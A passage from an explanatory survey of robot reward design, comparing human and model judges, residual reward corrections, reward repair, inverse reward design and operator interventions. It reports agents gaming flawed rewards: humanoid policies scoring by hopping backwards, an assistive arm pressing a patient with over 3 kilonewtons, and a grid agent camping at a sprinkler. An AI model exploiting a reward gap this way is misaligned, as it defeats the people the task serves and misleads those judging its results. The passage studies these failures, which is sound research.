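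### High scores for hopping backwards

The BIRD researchers also checked whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour. Two of them watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows benchmark scores and completion ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rank correlation between them in the last column.

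| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

People's ratings mostly agreed with the benchmark's scores on Meta-World, where results such as an open drawer are easy to see. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the benchmark's scores. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were lower, because the robots earned reward for upright forward movement that didn't look like walking or crawling.

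Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm alone was responsible, the researchers also wrote two movements by hand, one in which the robot hopped while facing backwards and one in which it rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The problem therefore lies at least partly in HumanoidBench's hand-designed formula, which multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort but doesn't describe how the legs should move. The Control Suite's one-legged walker earned reward through the same kind of gap.

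In Assistax, one policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The two raters co-authored the study, so they knew its purpose, and they can't represent people in general. On the few clips both saw, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. These limits matter less for the humanoids, since 70 of 73 ratings gave naturalness the lowest possible value. The correlation for Assistax is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

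Once a program can generate and test 40 rewards without help, it becomes harder to judge the trained agents reliably than to produce another reward. A better search also makes flawed judgment more harmful, because it is more likely to find behaviour that the judge wrongly approves.

### What a machine judge can see

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write rewards for a racing agent and another to choose between the trained agents. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, five of which were used to train agents. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents using video and recorded data such as the car's movements, and one of the researchers commented on the winner.

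Ten people familiar with the game watched videos of some of the same pairs and compared them, as a check on the judge. The table shows how often each judge agreed with a human choice.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and recorded data | 74.1% |
| Model with recorded data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

When the model had the recorded data, it agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Its agreement with people was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing when it had only video, even though people also had only video.

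Models wrote all the rewards and made all the comparisons, but the searches produced a valid agent far more often with a small amount of human feedback. An agent was valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than agents trained on the game's expert-designed reward. With human comments, all ten searches produced a valid agent, and three of those agents finished in better positions on average than agents trained on the expert-designed reward. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten searches produced a valid agent.

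Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard rewards that contradicted the judge's earlier choices. The coefficient predicted the judge's later choices clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, but each search collected at most 40, so the filter probably had little effect. A team that wants to screen rewards this way needs to collect comparisons first.

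Other methods use a model's answers as labels for a learned reward, as the 2017 researchers did with their contractors' answers. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) shows a vision-language model two images and asks it to describe how well each one achieves the goal. It then gives the model that description, asks for a preference, and uses the answers to train a reward network. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the model's preferences, without a reward network. It also avoids an older approach that rewards the agent for how closely an image matches a written description of the task, because those scores are often noisy and inconsistent.

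In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues give the language model numbers instead of pictures. For a four-legged robot, these record the commands, speed, rotation, body height, tilt and foot contacts. They chose numbers because models such as GPT-4o were slow and expensive with video and missed fine detail. To save time and money, each request contains five pairs. For each pair, the model can answer that one is better, that the two are equal or that it can't compare them. The researchers instruct it to change its standards as the robot improves, so that standing up counts early in training and the gait counts later.

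Jian and colleagues assume that 15% of the model's answers are random, compared with the 10% that the 2017 researchers assumed for people. They train nine reward networks on the answers and average the three that best predict answers held back from training. They report that LAPP taught a four-legged robot to do a backflip, which rewards written by people or language models had failed to do. But the agent also received a hand-designed reward, and LAPP failed without one in *MAPL*'s tests, so the backflip doesn't show that the model's labels can replace a hand-designed reward.

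A judge given numbers can consider what viewers can't see. A record of contact force would have exposed the scratching arm. But someone must choose which measurements the judge gets, just as an engineer chooses which terms to put in a reward.

The BIRD researchers also compared their visual judge, Claude Opus 5, with the human raters. On poor policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the humans' ratings. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. This measure also penalizes a judge for marking down a robot that hops backwards, so some of these errors may be sound judgments. Other errors occurred because the model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips and had them rendered again.

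## Can a hand-designed reward and human comparisons be combined?

LAPP trained a robot to backflip using a hand-designed reward and a learned one at the same time. Engineers often have a rough reward formula for a new task, and discarding it would be wasteful. Comparisons can help tune the formula's weights or guide a language model that rewrites it, but the result is still a formula. Other methods add a learned part to the formula, or treat the formula as evidence of what its designer wanted.

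### Learning only the correction

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the written reward unchanged and train a network to correct it:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰)

Here r⁰ is the *prior reward*, which exists before training starts, and r′ is the correction, or *residual*. The network learns r′ from human comparisons, using the usual cross-entropy loss on the sum of the two rewards. Suppose the prior rewards a robot arm for staying close to a puck. A clip of the arm hovering over the puck has a prior total of −2, and a clip of the arm knocking the puck towards its goal has −4. The prior alone gives the second clip a 12% chance of being preferred. If a person prefers it, the correction has to favor it by more than 2 points over 50 steps, or an average of more than 0.04 per step, to rank it higher. Where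 the prior already predicts people's answers, the correction can stay near zero. The correction is limited to between −1 and 1 at each step.

Cao and colleagues built this into PEBBLE and tested it on five Meta-World tasks with a synthetic teacher. The table gives success rates averaged over training.

| Prior reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (plain PEBBLE) | 64.4% |
| Object close to its goal | 69.9% |
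| Gripper close to the object | 76.3% |
| Both | 77.8% |
| Reward inferred from 50 demonstrations | 71.2% |
| Benchmark reward, without comparisons | 89.0% |

The gripper term does nearly as well as both terms together, probably because the arm has to reach an object before it can move it. This term also reduced the number of comparisons needed for pressing a button:

| Comparisons | Plain PEBBLE | With the gripper term |
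|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 85% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 96% |

With the prior, 1,000 comparisons worked about as well as 5,000 without it. However, on several of these tasks an agent could learn from the two-term prior with no comparisons, so that prior's high scores are weak evidence that the combination helps. Unlocking a door is a better test, because agents trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time. Adding the correction raised this to 100%.

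There is little evidence from human answers. With 400 of them on one task, opening a window, the method beat PEBBLE, but the interface displayed each clip's total reward above the animation, which may have influenced the answers. Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation, using answers from a synthetic teacher rather than people, and ran them on a real Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a cube and carried it to a goal 95% of the time with the prior and never without it.

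### What a bad formula can lock in

Even a badly wrong prior can do little harm. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the two-term prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the object and the object for staying away from its goal. The agent still learned to unlock the door every time, though more slowly than with plain PEBBLE. The correction network receives the prior as an input, so it can learn to reverse the prior's sign. For example, if the prior gives 0.3 where it should give −0.3, the network can add −0.6.

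Wrong answers from the teacher hurt performance more than this incorrect formula did. When the teacher reversed one answer in ten on the button task, average success over training fell to 18% for PEBBLE and 33% with the two-term prior.

The reversed prior was easy to correct because the agent's clips kept showing that it was wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a case where the clips don't reveal the error. In a small grid world, an agent should water every tomato, but the hand-designed reward also gives it credit for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The agent heads for the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. The teacher prefers runs that water more of these three, so the correction raises their value, and the next agent gets even more reward for staying in that part of the grid. Because the hand-designed reward draws the agent to the sprinkler,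 the agent never visits the tomatoes in the other half, and the teacher never gets to judge runs that water them.

Their remedy, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also learns an additive correction, but it compares the agent's runs with runs from a *reference policy*, such as an older controller. It also changes the loss:

loss = fit to the answers + λ₁ × (corrections to pairs the formula ranked correctly)² + λ₂ × (corrections to the preferred run in pairs it ranked wrongly)²

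Suppose the teacher prefers a run that waters five tomatoes to one that stays at the sprinkler. The program could raise the value of watering or lower the value of the sprinkler. The last term penalizes raising the value of watering, so the program mostly lowers the value of the sprinkler and leaves the rest of the formula alone. Both penalties weaken as the teacher gives more answers, so that the program can correct any other errors in the formula.

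Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repair on the grid and on Pan and colleagues' highway, epidemic and insulin environments. In the insulin task, they treated the patient's health as the true goal and cost as the flawed substitute, the reverse of the original experiment. After two rounds of comparisons, repair beat every alternative in every environment except the highway, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The plain correction method often did poorly. Repair matched or beat the alternatives even with a random reference policy.

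Even with these savings, each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons of long runs, because the program compared every sampled run of the agent with every sampled run of the reference policy. All the comparisons came from a synthetic teacher. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the reward still had some errors that the policy could exploit.

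### Adding two rewards with a weight

A simpler method learns a complete human reward separately and adds it to the written one:

r = r_task + λ × r_human

Someone has to choose λ, and the learned reward doesn't indicate what it should be. Suppose a robot can take a short route close to an obstacle, worth 10 points under the written reward, or a wider one worth 8. People always prefer the wider route. Three reward models, which differ only in how long they trained, all predict this:

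| Learned advantage of the wider route | Predicted chance that a person prefers it | Route chosen with λ = 0.2 | Route chosen with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | Short | Short |
| 5 | 99.3% | Short | Wide |
| 15 | Over 99.99% | Wide | Wide |

When people always give the same answer, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap in learned reward between the two behaviors grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. When answers vary, the gap reflects how consistent they are, not how much people care. Almost everyone may prefer the same version of a detail but be unwilling to accept any delay to get it. An engineer therefore has to try several values of λ and watch the resulting agents, repeating the trial and error that comparisons were meant to avoid.

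Rescaling both rewards to a standard spread makes λ easier to interpret, but the spread depends on the recordings. If the learned rewards for a set of safe routes have a spread of 5, a gap of 5 between two routes becomes 1. Adding crashes to the recordings might raise the spread to 20, and the same gap would become 0.25.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried weighted sums of a written reward and a human reward on a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained the human reward on 350 human comparisons. Some versions also used reasons such as "safe clearance", and others penalized rewards that were large or changed abruptly from step to step. Three annotators compared the robot's paths without knowing which policy had produced them. With the written reward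 alone, the robot succeeded 67.5% of the time.

| Human reward learned from | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, λ = 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons, with the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67% | 80% |

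Adding the plain learned reward did not help, but controlling its size and smoothness did. The best version depended on λ. The blind ratings may not show that people preferred the combination to the written reward. At each weight, the score for "comparisons only" and the average of the other three add up to about 100%, which suggests that annotators compared the learned versions with one another.

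Other teams set the balance between the two rewards by convention. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) clips both the hand-designed and the learned reward to between −0.5 and 0.5. This stops either reward from growing without limit, but using equal ranges is still a choice about how to weight them.

### Treating the formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from how engineers test a reward. A designer checks that the formula produces good behaviour in the situations at hand, so the formula is good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about any others. They express this as a probability:

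P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

A larger β assumes a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the formula:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map has grass and dirt but no lava, so the designer never thinks about lava. Every possible weight for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the formula provides no evidence about it. Suppose three weights remain equally likely, each step costs 1 point, and the robot can cross one square of lava in 5 steps or go around it in 10:

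| True weight of lava | Return through the lava | Return for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −25 | −10 |
| 0 | −5 | −10 |
| 20 | 15 | −10 |
| Average | −5 | −10 |
| Worst case | −25 | −10 |

A robot that takes the formula literally gives lava a weight of 0 and drives through it, and a robot that maximises the average does the same. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, so the inference prevents the side effect only when the planner is also cautious.

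In simulated grid worlds, this combination reliably avoided lava when the robot could recognise each type of terrain. It also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave different readings on lava, with one indicating a target. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and had no lava detector. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the reward literally, but both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

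The method does not carry over easily to robots with many joints, because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and has to solve a planning problem during inference. Its designers were also simulated. Because the method makes the robot cautious about anything unfamiliar, the robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose asking the designer follow-up questions, and a comparison would work well as one of them. One choice between a clip of the robot crossing lava and a clip of it taking the detour would rule out most of the wrong weights.

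### Taking over the controls

An operator who takes over a real robot's controls also expresses a preference. In the bell-pressing experiments of Mo and colleagues, the program stores the operator's action and the robot's rejected one, and adds a term to the policy's loss:

gate(s) × (distance to the operator's action − distance to the rejected action)

The task reward stays separate, and the robot uses it to estimate the long-run value Q of each action. These estimates set the gate's target:

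gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q of the operator's action − Q of the robot's current action)))

If the operator's action is worth 1 point more than the robot's, the gate's target is 0.73. If the robot has since found an action worth 1 point more than the operator's, the target falls to 0.27, and the robot relies more on its own experience. Where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards 0.

The table shows success rates on a real Franka arm running without human help. HIL-SERL mainly uses human interventions as extra training data, SILRI imitates them, and HACO learns from them without the task reward.

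| Task | Mo and colleagues | HIL-SERL | SILRI | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 36% | 46% | 6% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 16% | 66% | 4% |

When Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning on the task reward from their method, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. With the gate fixed at 0.5, success was 76%, even though the learned gate also averaged about 0.5. The learned gate helped because it was high close to the bell, where guidance mattered most, and lower elsewhere.

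Operators aren't always right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of an intervention as a further signal, penalising the steps just before it, most heavily the last one. It scales this penalty to the task reward and applies it only to the first few interventions in an episode, because otherwise the penalty could outweigh the reward for success. Human feedback therefore still has to be weighted against the task reward, even when no separate reward is learned from it.

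### Who writes and who compares

These methods suggest dividing the work between an engineer and the people who compare clips. The engineer writes reward terms for clear events, such as collisions, and for quantities that clips don't show, such as torque. The people's comparisons convey style and trade-offs, such as how smoothly to move or how much speed to give up to move more carefully.

The ablation by Ni and colleagues supports a looser version of this, because they used models rather than people for both parts of the reward. A language model wrote and revised the formulas, and a vision-language model compared videos to train the learned part.

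| Tasks | Written part only | Learned part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Meta-World tasks, average success | 83% | 59% | 99% |
| Hammering a nail, success | 54% | 49% | 98% |
| Folding a cloth, return | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Straightening a rope, return | 18.6 | 19.0 | 20.6 |

The hand-designed part of the reward did better with rigid objects, and the learned part did better with cloth and rope, whose shape is hard to describe in a formula. But the learned part also took images as input, which may explain its advantage with cloth and rope. The scores measure whether the robot completed the task, not its style, and no people took part in the comparisons.

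Some style preferences can be written into the reward by hand, without comparisons. *Assistax* (2025), the set of assistive tasks in which one arm pressed dangerously hard, includes terms for a patient's preferred range of force, preferred speed and dislike of repeated poking. Together these terms make up 40% to 50% of the highest reward available per step. When people do compare clips, a single overall preference doesn't show whether they liked a clip for its speed or its care. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name qualities such as speed or carefulness and compare clips on each one separately. On six manipulation tasks, four of them on real robots, this beat methods that used only a success signal or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points.

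None of these experiments directly tests the proposed division by having the engineer set only the limits, the comparers judge only the style, and outsiders compare the result with each approach alone. Written reward terms are also flawed as limits, because a learned reward added to them can outweigh a penalty. With a correction between −1 and 1, the learned part can favour one step over another by up to 2 points, so six such steps are enough to outweigh a collision penalty of 10. A limit set in the controller holds regardless of the learned reward.
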